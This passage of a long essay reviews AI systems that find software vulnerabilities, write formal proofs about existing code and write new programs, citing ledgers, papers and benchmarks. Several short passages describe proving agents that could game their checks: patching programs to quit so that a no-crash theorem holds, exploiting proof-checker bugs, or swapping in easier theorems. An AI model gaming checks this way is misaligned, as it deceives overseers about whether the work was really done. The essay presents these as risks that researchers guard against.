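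The firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed. Anthropic sends them the most serious candidates first, so the rate for the rest could be higher or lower, and the total could differ from the nearly 36,000 real vulnerabilities that a 94% rate would give. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the confirmed findings include duplicates and bugs that maintainers won't fix, for example because an attacker can't normally reach the code. The number of reported findings fell in November, partly because Anthropic had discovered that many were duplicates. The number of patches is the most reliable figure, but it lags because patches take a long time.

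Critics have mostly focused on the severity ratings. In April Anthropic cited 89% agreement between its model and outside reviewers on 198 ratings. Schneier and Lie called this impressive but incomplete, because Anthropic had shown only its successes and nobody knew how often the model raised false alarms. They noted that similar models that caught nearly every real bug also reported bugs in code that developers had already fixed.

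By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*. They judged 1,587 (91%) to be real, so false alarms were less of a problem than critics had feared. But only 1,094 (62%) kept a high or critical rating. The other 493 real bugs were less serious than the model had estimated.

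Outsiders also have trouble checking the ratings. Garrity, who writes for VulnCheck, noted that the ledger omits the individual scores behind each severity rating, such as how much access an attacker needs. VulnCheck later found that Anthropic's summary gave 421 patched vulnerabilities while the ledger showed only 202. In June, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) called the data "fishy" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without the details. Many of the bugs are real whatever their ratings, since projects such as Firefox and radare2 have confirmed hundreds themselves, but it is much less certain how many are dangerous.

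### Logic bugs and the missing oracle

A memory checker could confirm most of the bugs so far, but not a logic bug, in which the program breaks one of its own rules without crashing or accessing the wrong memory.

matklad (2026), in *Finding Bugs*, gives a simple example from a library that searches text for patterns. The pattern ".abb|b" means "any character followed by abb, or else a single b". In the text "zabb", the first match should be the whole text, but an old version of the library returned only the final "b". A fuzzer that watches for crashes would never notice. matklad wrote one that had an oracle for the correct answers, and it found this bug and another one. (matklad already knew what to look for, which made it easier.) Most parts of a browser have no second program that reliably gives the right answer.

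Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), published on 2 December, tests whether AI models can work out the rules for themselves. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, describes the experiment. The researchers collected 21 logic bugs disclosed between 2016 and 2026. Nine were in SQLite, a database, and the others were in libraries for images and file compression. The model received the unfixed code and had three attempts at each bug, with up to 1,000 inputs per attempt. It succeeded if any input gave different results in the unfixed and fixed versions.

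In half of the trials, the researchers also told the model which rule the program was breaking. They compared four methods, using a model called Claude Mythos 5:

| Method | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the code and testing ideas | 11 | 20 |
| Arguing informally that the code is correct | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 13, of which the tool confirmed 2 |
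| Fuzzing with AI help | 0 | 1 |

(Symbolic execution runs a program on symbols instead of specific values, and then solves equations to find an input that breaks a rule.)

Knowing the rule nearly doubled the first method's success and more than doubled the second's. Much of the difficulty is therefore in working out what the program should do, which is the specification problem again. This also explains why fuzzing did so badly even with a model's help. A model has one advantage here, because it was trained on a great deal of code and can often guess what the programmer meant. Given Alice's function, a model might well flag that it treats an empty message as an error.

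Newer models did better. When they had to read the code without being told the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 1 of the 21 bugs, Opus 4.5 found 5, Mythos 5 found 11 and Mythos 5.2 found 15. With so few bugs, Mythos 5.2's result is compatible with a true success rate from about 48% to 89%. People had already found all 21 bugs, and bugs that everyone has missed may be harder to find.

The experiment also used the fixed version of each program as its oracle, but no fixed version exists for an unknown bug. Someone has to read each new report and decide whether the program breaks the rule or the model has the rule wrong. The researchers nevertheless found new logic bugs in macOS, the Rust compiler, the security firmware Caliptra, and even the part of Linux that checks small programs before running them in the kernel.

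### Can defenders find every bug?

Mozilla announced its April results under the title "The zero-days are numbered". (A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers can use before the developers know about it.) Its argument runs as follows:

1. A program has a finite number of vulnerabilities.
2. People designed Firefox in separate parts so that other people could understand it. It is complex, but not endlessly so, and an expert could in principle have found each of the bugs that the AI found.
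3. Mozilla knows of no kind of vulnerability that people can find and the model can't.
4. Until now, an attacker could spend months looking for one bug, while defenders couldn't afford to look that hard everywhere. If every discovery becomes cheap, defenders can find the bugs first and attackers lose this advantage.

The first step is true of any program that stays the same, but Firefox changes every day. Suppose developers add a new vulnerabilities a month, and searchers find and fix a fraction b of the N hidden ones. The number stops changing when bN = a, so that

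N = a/b.

If developers add 20 vulnerabilities a month and searchers find 5% of the hidden ones each month, the number still hidden will settle at 400. If AI raises the discovery rate to 50%, that number falls to 40 but never to zero. In both cases, searchers eventually find 20 a month, because they can't keep finding more than developers add.

The example gives a rough test of Mozilla's optimism. After b, the share of remaining vulnerabilities found each month, rises to 50%, the surplus halves every month. Six months later, only about 46 vulnerabilities remain and searchers find about 23 a month, close to the old level. Mozilla was still fixing far more than that in Firefox six months after April. Either there were far too many vulnerabilities for searchers to exhaust in that time, or better models kept raising b, or developers had been adding more vulnerabilities than anyone realised.

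Developers can also reduce a, the rate at which new vulnerabilities enter the code. Mozilla plans to have AI scan each change as it is added. If this caught 90% of new vulnerabilities, the 40 hidden ones in the example would eventually fall to 4. So although a search of constantly changing code can never be complete, the number of hidden vulnerabilities can still become very low.

Fixes can introduce bugs too. If one fix in ten adds a new vulnerability, the formula becomes N = a/(0.9b), and N rises only from 40 to about 44. The effect is small unless hurried developers make mistakes much more often than that. Over 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's campaign, but a project with one maintainer and 372 reports can't give each fix the same attention.

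Stronger models are a more serious problem for the argument, because N includes bugs that today's models can't find. Mythos Preview found 271 bugs in Firefox, where Opus 4.6 had found 22. However, Mozilla had also improved its search system, and LWN's commenters rightly noted that the comparison wasn't controlled. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) reports that an unreleased model was still finding critical vulnerabilities in browsers and operating systems in October. A better model may also show that a known bug is worse than people thought. GPT-6 Cyber wrote working attacks for 948 of 1,724 known Linux vulnerabilities, while an earlier OpenAI model with the same tools wrote them for 166.

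Mozilla answers with the second step of its argument, that there is a limit to how subtle a bug can be in code that people can understand. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from bugs that a model had already found and explained, and people can follow explanations of many things they would never have discovered. Even if the limit exists, the results so far don't show how close any model is to it.

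The objection that worries me least for Firefox and most for everything else would be unmaintained software.

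## Proofs of existing software written by AI

However long people or AI systems search a program for bugs, they can't be sure they have found them all. A proof can show that the program is free of the kinds of failure it covers. Until recently, proofs took too much work for all but a few projects. The proof of seL4 took 20 person-years for less than 10,000 lines of code.

Language models have made proofs much easier to produce. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, by a researcher at the formal methods company Galois, describes an early trial of Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code. The agent completed many complex proof steps alone but still needed an expert as its "project manager". In *Prediction* (December 2025), the computer scientist Kleppmann expected AI to bring formal verification into ordinary software development. Models often make things up, but he argued that this does little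 harm in a proof, because the proof checker rejects the wrong step and the agent tries again. He said he would prefer AI-written code with a proof to handcrafted code without one.

### From a fuzz target to a theorem

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, announced proofs about 123 open-source libraries. All of them take part in OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that fuzzes open-source software continuously. Hardly any such library has a formal specification, but each of these already had fuzz targets, and the researchers turned those into theorems. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, who criticise the method, describe its steps:

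1. A compiler combines a library and one of its fuzz targets into a single program for RISC-V, a type of processor with a fairly simple instruction set. For C and C++ code, it adds checks called sanitizers, which stop the program if it accesses memory it shouldn't or does something the language leaves undefined. Errors that might have gone unnoticed then become crashes.
2. A tool combines this program with Theorem's mathematical models of the processor and of a Linux process, and generates the theorem to prove. Nobody writes any part of the theorem by hand.
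3. A Claude agent writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq checks it.
4. If the agent finds a bug that makes the theorem false, it patches the library. The tool then generates a new theorem about the patched program, and the agent tries to prove that one.

Let x be the input and e the environment, which includes the layout of memory and the operating system's replies to the program. The theorem is roughly

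for all x and e, if x is smaller than 64 MB, the program ends normally.

The proof covers every input below 64 MB, and the number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. If Bob's message-reading function were in one of these libraries, a message with a false length would make a sanitizer stop the program. The theorem would then be false, so the agent would have to add the missing length check before proving it.

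Step 4 also makes it easy for the agent to cheat by patching the program to quit immediately, so that it never crashes. The researchers therefore penalised patches, gave the agent extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logged and audited every patch.

### Results and costs

The agents proved theorems for 239 fuzz targets and, in the process, found hundreds of bugs in code that OSS-Fuzz had been testing. Some of the bugs appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers rarely try because large inputs slow them down. Those bugs may matter less in practice, but an attacker can send a large file as easily as a small one.

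Together the proofs have about 180 million lines of Rocq. Lim and colleagues put a typical proof at about 600,000 lines, which fits this total better than the billion lines some people quote. For one target in cJSON, a library that reads a common data format, the agent wrote about 630,000 lines of proof about 391 lines of C. That is 1,600 lines of proof for each line of code, compared with about 23 for seL4's original proof and about seven for CompCert. One reason for the high ratio is that the theorem is about machine instructions, and each line of C becomes several of them, plus the sanitizers' checks.

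Nobody has to read the proofs, so their length matters mainly because of the computing they require. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word. Suppose a line of proof takes 15 tokens and a million tokens cost $25. Writing out the cJSON proof once would then cost about $240, and all 180 million lines about $68,000. The agents also had to read code and try steps that failed. If this raised token use twentyfold, the cJSON proof would cost $4,700 and the whole project $1.35 million, or less than $6,000 per fuzz target. The true cost could be quite different, but it would have to be far higher to approach that of seL4. Lim and colleagues still list token cost among the things the method's developers need to reduce.

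In a test with seven planted bugs, the proof caught all seven and random testing caught two. The proof's perfect score is not very surprising, because any bug that can make the target crash makes the theorem false, and no valid proof exists until someone removes the bug. The result for random testing is more informative, but finding two of seven bugs is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 4% to 71%. The people who plant bugs also decide how hard they are to find by chance. A fairer comparison is the hundreds of real bugs that OSS-Fuzz had not led developers to fix.

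### What the theorems leave out

If the agent found a bug in a library, the theorem is about the patched version. Users don't benefit until the maintainers accept and release the patch, which can take a long time, as Anthropic's ledger of reported vulnerabilities shows.

The theorem also doesn't cover the program most people run. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes Anthropic and Theorem's statement that "most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM". Most people's programs also load glibc, the usual Linux version of C's standard library, when they start, while the verified programs have a simpler version, musl, built in. The bugs that the agents found in the C code probably exist on other processors too, so the patches should help there as well, but the guarantee doesn't transfer automatically.

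Several kinds of failure are outside the theorem even on RISC-V:

- A program can give a wrong answer without crashing, as Alice's does. Some fuzz targets check the answer too, for example by compressing data, decompressing it and comparing the result with the original. In those cases the theorem covers the check as well.
- Inputs of 64 MB or more don't count. The qmail vulnerability needed a header line of almost 4 GB. (The researchers can raise the limit, but then the agent has to do the proof again.)
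- The sanitizers don't detect every memory error. If one field of a record overflows into the next field of the same record, the usual memory checker doesn't notice.
- A program can leak a secret through its timing and still end normally.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) was fairly careful about these limits and called the results "bounded no-crash properties".

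Lim and colleagues, who have worked on fuzzing for a decade, consider a different omission more serious. A fuzz target usually calls a few of a library's functions in a fixed order, so the theorem covers only programs that use the library in that way. They give an example of a small library that reads a stream of c bytes piece by piece. It keeps track of its position p, and when a program asks for ℓ more bytes, it should copy

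min(ℓ, c − p)

bytes, since only c − p are left. By mistake, it copies min(ℓ, c). The fuzz target opens a stream, reads up to 64 bytes from it once, and closes it. The position is zero for the only read, so the two formulas give the same number, and the theorem is true for every input.

A normal program might instead read 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream. The second read runs from position 40 to position 80, 16 bytes past the end of the stream. The library has a vulnerability much like Bob's, despite a valid proof that its fuzz target never crashes.

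To find out how much the real fuzz targets leave out, Lim and colleagues looked at 29 of the 32 libraries for which Anthropic and Theorem had published proofs. They counted how many of each library's public functions appeared in its fuzz target. They then had AI agents write a replacement, which they call a verification harness, and counted again:

| Library | Functions in the fuzz target | Functions in the verification harness |
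|---|---|---|
| cJSON | 6.5% | 100% |
| zlib (compression) | 58.0% | 93.2% |
| bzip2 (compression) | 33.3% | 100% |
| Leptonica (images) | 10.2% | 97.5% |
| SPIRV-Tools (graphics programs) | 6.0% | 62.9% |
| Average of all 29 | 22.1% | 89.3% |

The first column probably makes the proofs look narrower than they are. A single call to cJSON's parser runs much of the code that handles untrusted data, while many of the other functions may do very little. But the count also ignores the order of calls, and even a fuzz target that calls every function may call them in only one order, like the one in the example.

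A verification harness treats its input as a list of instructions. In the example, it reads two bytes at a time, using the first to choose between opening, reading and closing, and the second to set the amount of data. It skips any call that would break the library's rules, such as reading from a closed stream, because a crash after such a call would be the calling program's fault. To state these rules precisely, Lim and colleagues use a logic of time. For instance, the rule that a program may not read before it opens a stream is

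¬read W open,

where ¬ means "not" and W, or "weak until", means that the left side holds until the right side happens, or forever if it never does. Another formula repeats the requirement after every close. Across the 29 libraries, the agents extracted 234 rules of this kind.

This is a clear improvement, but a proof about such a harness would not cover "every well-behaved client." The example harness opens only one stream at a time, a limitation that Lim and colleagues criticize in the fuzz target. Its streams have at most 255 bytes because one byte sets the length, and it never requests more than 63 bytes at once. A bug that appears only when a program reads two long files in turn would still go unnoticed, so even a better specification can leave things out, including in an example that fits on a page.

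Nobody has yet proved the theorems for the new harnesses, which Lim and colleagues released as a challenge. These proofs will be harder because, although the fuzz target always starts from a fresh stream, the harness can make any number of calls, so the prover has to find a fact that stays true after each one. In the example, that fact is p ≤ c, which holds at the start, when p = 0. A correct read moves the position to p + min(ℓ, c − p), which is at most p + (c − p) = c, so the fact still holds. With the faulty formula, the position can reach 80 in a stream of 64 bytes, so the proof fails at the faulty read. A proof for a real library needs similar facts about all its data structures.

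Lim and colleagues fuzzed the libraries with the new harnesses and found new bugs, so the gap they describe exists in real software as well as in their example.

### Proving the code behind Signal

In November 2026, Google DeepMind published a more ambitious kind of proof about libsignal, the main library of the messaging app Signal. It was meant to show that the code protects messages against an attacker, which is a much stronger guarantee than that the code won't crash.

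Signal constantly changes its encryption keys. Suppose the key for one message is k₁ and the next is k₂ = H(k₁), where H is a function that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. An attacker who steals k₂ can't recover k₁, so the earlier message stays secret. This property is called forward secrecy. But the attacker can calculate k₃ = H(k₂) and read later messages. To prevent this, the two phones regularly exchange new secrets and mix them into the keys, so the attacker loses access again. This property is called post-compromise security. A programmer who mixes up k₁ and k₂, or uses one key twice, can break either property even if the design is sound. Earlier proofs about such designs did not show whether the code followed them.

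Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, describe a system with four parts:

- An agent writes the specification in Lean with human guidance.
- A formal model defines what each machine instruction does on AArch64, the 64-bit ARM processors found in most phones.
- A team of prover agents works on the proofs without human help.
- A gatekeeper accepts a proof only if Lean's checker confirms that it proves the approved specification.

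The gatekeeper stops a prover from replacing a hard theorem with an easier one. The system proved forward secrecy, post-compromise security, authentication (each side knows who it is talking to) and the secrecy of the handshake that starts a conversation. The handshake and the later key changes include protection against future quantum computers. Chaudhuri and colleagues call these the first proofs to connect such guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used cryptographic protocol.

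They used two styles of proof. A symbolic proof assumes that encryption is perfect. The attacker can intercept, copy and combine messages, but can decrypt them only with the right key. Such proofs are good at finding mistakes in the order of steps, but they miss any attack that relies on an operation the model doesn't include. For example, the KRACK attacker recovers a Wi-Fi message by combining two encrypted ones bit by bit, and a symbolic model doesn't include that operation unless someone adds it.

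A computational proof treats messages as strings of bits and the attacker as any program with limited running time. Its conclusion is usually a bound such as

chance of breaking the protocol ≤ q × (chance of solving some hard mathematical problem) + ε,

where q depends on how many conversations the attacker can watch and ε is tiny. If q is 2²⁰, about a million, and the chance of solving the problem is 2⁻¹²⁸, the first term is 2⁻¹⁰⁸. This is a stronger kind of guarantee, though it still depends on the problem being as hard as people think.

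The paper puts the proofs at about 6.5 million lines of Lean. 日本時事新聞's *グーグル、AIで暗号アプリ「Signal」の実装を数学的に証明 4週間で600万行超* (2026) reported that the agents wrote more than six million lines in four weeks, or over 200,000 a day. DeepMind's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), instead gives "over three million lines". The difference doesn't affect whether the theorems are true, but it is probably too large to be due to rounding. The announcement may leave out some types of line, such as those that a program generated automatically, or its figure may date from an earlier stage of the work.

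*Шифрование Signal прошло математическую проверку Google. Но вопросы к безопасности остались* (Antipov, 2026) gives the size of the code as 560 kilobytes. An AArch64 instruction takes four bytes, so the code has at most 140,000 instructions, with about 46 lines of proof for each.

The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and the model of the processor. These lines are only 0.4% of the total, but they are more than twice the length of the program in Marcus's bet. A reviewer who carefully read 100 lines an hour would need 260 hours. Much of the processor model should be reusable for other programs.

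VPNLab.io's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) lists what the proofs don't cover: group chats, the Android and iPhone apps, side channels such as timing, and key generation. Signal could therefore be unsafe even if every theorem holds. If a phone generated predictable keys, an attacker could read everything, and malware that takes over the app can read messages after the app has decrypted them. As EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out, the machine code that DeepMind verified belongs to a small program built around the library for one-to-one conversations, not to the app that people install.

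The agents found no new flaws in the parts they covered, while Claude found hundreds of bugs in the OSS-Fuzz libraries. This may be because cryptographers had examined libsignal very closely and its developers wrote most of it in Rust, which prevents most memory errors. It could also mean that the specification permits some mistakes. Chaudhuri and colleagues tested for this by putting past bugs back into the code. If a proof still succeeds despite a known flaw, the specification is missing a requirement. But people who know which bugs they will use can easily make sure the specification excludes them, so the test can't measure how well the specification covers unknown bugs.

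### Who checks the specification?

Keles (2026) argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that outsiders can't easily check what a proof means, though he doesn't doubt that AI has made proofs easier to produce. Anyone can confirm a bug report by running the program on the input that makes it fail. A proof shows that the program doesn't fail on any input, but to know what that guarantees, people have to check the definitions of "program", "input" and "fail". Keles calls the trusted part of the new proofs "still huge" because it includes models of the processor and a Linux process.

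When verification took years, the researchers' reputations and a long peer review gave some assurance that the theorem was worth proving. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of verified software a thousandfold, far more than reviewers can handle. He wants people to stop using the phrase "formally verified software" and instead name the properties proved. He acknowledges that Anthropic and DeepMind stated their assumptions and limits.

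His point about names seems right, because readers could easily take "123 verified libraries" to mean 123 libraries without bugs. I would put less weight on the size of the trusted part, because developers can use one processor model for every program and test it against a real chip by running the same instructions on both. But a mistake in the model could undermine all 239 theorems at once. Ebner's proof about a JavaScript engine had this problem when its model of memory addresses was too optimistic.

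Proof checkers also can't be relied on as fully as Kleppmann suggested. Monniaux and Boulmé thought it very unlikely that someone would exploit a bug in Rocq by accident. But an AI agent that gets credit only for accepted proofs tries enormous numbers of steps and keeps whatever the checker accepts, so it might exploit such a bug by chance. Keles mentions that people now consider this danger when they discuss new Lean proofs, and that a separate tool for validating the proofs is becoming standard.

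Tolmach and Klaus (2026) made a related argument in *The proof is in the spec*, a few weeks before either project appeared. As proofs become easier to produce, they argue, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and about which model of the software. They were responding to a post by Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code. He had asked a Claude model to describe part of Anthropic's software in Lean, and the attempt led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but say that finding them doesn't establish whether the code is correct. Both work for Runtime Verification, which sells verification services, so they have a commercial reason to think that experts are still needed.

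They give two reasons to worry when an AI writes everything. First, the AI's model of the software may not match the code. When researchers asked Claude to model the part of the etcd database that keeps several computers in agreement, it essentially returned the textbook version of the algorithm. The model passed every check but had little to do with etcd. In the researchers' benchmark, specifications written by leading AIs scored close to 100% for syntax but about 46% for agreement with the real code.

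Second, the specification may not match what people want. Cornish and colleagues gave AI systems deliberately false mathematical steps to translate into Lean, including "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the right answer is 9 × 5 = 45). One system translated this step but made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the theorem was empty, like the one for SP1, and the false step could be proved. In another study, 89.5% of an agent's Lean statements compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. Having a second AI judge the specifications helps only partly, as such judges missed a quarter of the faulty ones in a further study.

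Proofs about machine code largely avoid the first problem, because the theorem is about the actual program and nobody has to translate it. The methods differ in how they handle the second problem. In Anthropic and Theorem's method, a tool generates the theorem, so the agent can't quietly weaken it, but the theorem is only as good as the fuzz target. AlphaProof Code can prove much deeper properties, but people have to make sure that the agent wrote them down correctly, and most software projects don't have cryptographers to do this, as DeepMind did.

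Trying to prove that code meets even a weak specification can help an agent find bugs it would otherwise miss. Category Labs, which develops software for the Monad blockchain, had models write Rocq proofs about its C++ code. According to a summary on the link site backlist, the models missed bugs in ordinary code review but found them when they had to construct a proof, probably because a prover has to justify lines that a reviewer might skip. However, trying to prove that a program doesn't crash will seldom expose logic bugs.

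### Could the method reach a browser?

The amount of proof needed doesn't by itself make verifying a browser impractical. Ebner's agents wrote about 75 lines of proof for each line of C, and the cJSON proof has about 1,600 for each line. At those rates, the 15.6 million lines of C++, C and Rust in Firefox would take between 1.2 billion and 25 billion lines of proof. At the prices assumed earlier, that would cost between $9 million and $190 million, which is expensive but not absurd for software with hundreds of millions of users. But this estimate is probably too low, because it assumes that proof grows only in proportion to code, and the parts of a browser interact a great deal.

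The larger problem is that the existing models leave out things browsers do all the time, including concurrency. Anthropic and Theorem's model covers programs with a single thread, which do one thing at a time, but a browser runs many threads that share memory. Two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and on modern processors one thread's changes can also reach another out of order. There are methods for proving things about such programs without checking every ordering, but these methods need a precise model of shared memory and rules for which thread may change which data, and most browser code doesn't state such rules.

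Browsers also write new machine code while they run. Ebner's proof shows that a model can include this, at least for a small engine. The model has to describe when the processor starts using the new instructions, which Ebner got wrong at first. A real browser's JavaScript engine is far larger and optimises much more aggressively.

The type of processor also matters. Leip describes a project by the security company Zellic and its partner V12 to prove things about programs that use the usual C library and run on x86, the type of processor in most desktop computers. Before starting its own work, such a program executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as the RISC-V version. A function that compares two pieces of text takes 14 instructions in the simple library and 316 in the one Zellic had to handle. The team started in September 2026 and by the end of October had a proof covering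 complete runs of a small program, which is fast progress but still a long way from a proof about a browser. The proof assumes a single thread, a particular model of processor and an operating system that never refuses a request for memory, and it doesn't rule out a crash while the program is starting up.

Even with better models, the theorem for a browser would need a different form. A fuzz target reads one input and ends, while a browser may run for weeks and keep taking in new data. Its developers would have to prove that nothing bad happens at any point, as Jang and colleagues did for the small kernel in Quark. They would also have to describe how web pages may use thousands of functions. Lim and colleagues left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, another encryption library, because each has more than 2,000 public functions. A harness covering them all would be too long to review properly.

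Finally, the source code keeps changing. A proof about machine code applies to one compiled program, and adding a line of source code can move many of the instructions after it. Firefox changes about 200 times a day, so repairing a proof after every change would cost $73 million a year at $1,000 per repair. Developers could save most of this by proving only the releases and reusing proofs for parts that haven't changed, but a way to reuse proofs even between programs that share a library still has to be developed.

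The libraries inside a browser are much better candidates. An image decoder takes one file and returns a picture, so it resembles a fuzz target, and it often runs in a single thread. Developers could prove that such a decoder never accesses memory outside its own on the processors people use, then repeat the proof when they update the library. Browsers already use zlib, one of the libraries with a published proof, for the similar task of decompressing web pages. Browser developers would still have to prove, or at least test, that the surrounding code calls the library correctly.

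## How reliable the software written by AI is

To meet Marcus's criterion, an AI must write a new program, which is different from finding bugs in existing code or proving properties of it. Researchers have tested AI-written code on thousands of short tasks. For programs as large as a browser or a compiler, the only evidence comes from demonstrations, whose makers chose what to build and which results to publish.

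### Code that works but isn't secure

BaxBench, a 2025 benchmark, has a model write the server side of a web application, then runs tests to check that the program works and attacks to check that it is secure. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o1, wrote working programs 62% of the time, and on average attacks succeeded against about half of each model's working programs. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) cites a later result for Claude Opus 4.5, whose programs worked and resisted every attack in 56% of tasks. This rose to 69% when the prompt named the weaknesses that the attacks would use, so the model was able to prevent some attacks that it didn't prevent by default.

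Farinha also tried giving the model general security requirements from a manual Farinha had written. Across 28 tasks, the share of working programs that resisted every attack rose from 65% to 86%. But fewer programs worked, so the number that both worked and resisted every attack rose only from 17 to 18. Several of the new failures occurred because the programs were stricter than the tests allowed for. One program required passwords of at least eight characters, while the test used "pass1". The task description gave no minimum length, so it is debatable whether the program or the test was wrong.

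*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) introduced a harder test, LSCBench, based on 150 real vulnerabilities. Each vulnerability became three tasks, in which the vulnerable code was removed from its project as a few functions, whole files, or a larger part of the source code. An agent had to write the missing code from a description that didn't mention security. Hidden tests then checked whether the code worked and replayed the original attack. The six agents wrote working code in 74% to 91% of the 450 tasks, but the best agent, using Claude Fable 5, wrote working code that withstood the attack in only 25% of the tasks.

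In one task, the agent had to import an archive of files in YAML, a common text format for data. By default, the usual library lets a YAML file choose what type of object the program creates, which an attacker can exploit. Kimi K3 used the default and failed all four security tests, although it wrote 33 checks for its own code and passed all 14 hidden functional tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's safe mode and passed both sets of tests.

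The agents did best on memory safety, where 34% of attempts succeeded. They did worst on protecting confidential data, with one success in 144 attempts. Careful programmers check array bounds out of habit, but a program's description often leaves out which data is confidential. Adding one sentence asking for secure code raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 25% to 46%, but hardly helped with confidential data.

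Security didn't get worse when the agents had more code to write. For GPT-5.6 Sol it improved, and its code was secure in nearly a third of the largest tasks. Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent filling a small gap follows the surrounding code and so recreates the original mistake. Some agents also seemed to remember the original project and reproduced its code, including the vulnerability.

Other benchmarks give very different results. Compagna (2026), in *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*, reports a test on about 200 tasks from SusVibes, which is also based on past vulnerabilities. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes SecureVibeBench, which has 105 tasks in C and C++. The highest score comes from *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026), which used 48 tasks.

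| Tasks | System | Code works and passes the security tests |
|---|---|---|
| The set of 48 | Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 | 87% |
| BaxBench | Claude Opus 4.5 | 56% |
| SusVibes | Claude Code with Fable 5.1 | 37% |
| LSCBench | Claude Code with Fable 5 | 25% |
| SecureVibeBench | Best of several agents | 24% |

The choice of tasks probably explains most of this range. Wu's team deliberately favoured vulnerabilities whose fixes changed many files and lines, so these scores don't measure how often an AI writes insecure code in ordinary work.

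Scores on a single benchmark are better for measuring progress. Compagna's employer, the security company Endor Labs, has run SusVibes on one model after another. *Claude Opus 4.7 sets new records* (Haynes, 2026) reported a best score of 22.9% in April, and by September the best score was 37.4%. Endor Labs doesn't count solutions that it believes a model remembered from training or looked up. Excluding them lowered Claude Opus 5's score from 46% to 32%.

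None of these benchmarks has a proper human baseline. Wu's team took every LSCBench task from a vulnerability that human programmers wrote, so in a sense those programmers scored zero on its security tests. Comparing them with AI on these tasks would be unfair, since Claude would also start with a score of zero on a benchmark built from its own vulnerabilities.

Some LSCBench tasks involve more than 10,000 lines, and the largest removes 46,423. But the average task has only 11 functional tests and 7 security tests, which check known requirements and one known vulnerability. An agent can pass them all and still leave many bugs, so even the largest tasks don't test whether code is bug-free.

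### Programs written with their proofs

Some benchmarks require a proof instead of tests. CLEVER has 161 short programming problems, each with an English description and a formal specification that a person wrote. An AI has to complete four steps in Lean:

1. Translate the description into its own formal specification.
2. Prove that its specification is equivalent to the human one.
3. Write the program.
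4. Prove that the program meets the human specification.

In the original tests, no system completed all four steps for more than one problem. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, tried again with three newer agents, and the best one completed all four for 59 problems. Most of the remaining failures came from problems with the human-written specifications. The researchers found that 80 of the 161 were arguably wrong, and CLEVER's makers reviewed and accepted every finding. An AI that translates the description correctly can't prove that its specification is equivalent to a wrong one.

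In another 13 cases, both specifications were reasonable but different. For example, if the description asks for the largest number in a list, one person might return 0 for an empty list and another an error. When Sosso and colleagues counted only problems with sound specifications and accepted any reasonable reading, the agents completed up to 96%. The agents judged what was reasonable, although the researchers inspected the best agent's work.

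This is good evidence that AI can write short functions and prove them correct. But people got about half of the specifications wrong, even though the functions are usually only a few lines long. Engineers working on a product might be more careful than researchers writing 161 specifications for a benchmark, but a 10,000-line program needs a much longer specification.

Results depend strongly on the language. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) tested nine models on 157 tasks from VERINA, a similar benchmark. At least one model solved 87% of the tasks in Dafny, a language whose tools find much of the proof automatically, and 47% in Verus, which checks programs in Rust. In Lean, where the AI has to write more of the proof itself, the nine models together solved 25% of a slightly larger set, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026). Scores have also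 risen quickly. On DafnyBench, where the AI only has to supply missing proof hints, the best score by a single model rose from about 68% to 89%, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026).

*P³* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a more realistic benchmark built from 108 open-source libraries. It requires several functions from each library and includes theorems about how they work together. For example, a program that saves a setting and then looks it up should get the same value back. To check a specification, the researchers make small changes to the program's behaviour and see whether the specification rules them out. The tasks average about five functions per library (511 in total), so they are still far smaller than whole programs.

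Li's team also found that agents did better when they planned the program and its proof together. On one hard problem, deleting an item from a balanced tree, an agent that wrote the program first gave up in one attempt after 6,344 lines. When it planned the two together, it solved the problem in 1,105 lines.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes a collection of new security software that AI agents wrote and verified in SPARK, a language for critical systems. The proof tool checked 49,280 conditions. This is a case report without a comparison group, but it shows that agents can produce proofs for new code on a larger scale than the benchmarks require.

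### Browsers, compilers and other large programs

In January 2026 Cursor, which makes a programming tool, announced that its agents had written a web browser in about a week. The browser had more than a million lines of code. Outside programmers soon reported that the published version didn't compile, and Cursor's engineers had to repair it. The repaired browser displayed real websites recognisably, but with visible mistakes. Cursor had said the browser was written "from scratch", but it used existing libraries for some of the hardest parts, including reading HTML and running JavaScript. Marcus's rule against combining existing libraries would probably disqualify it.

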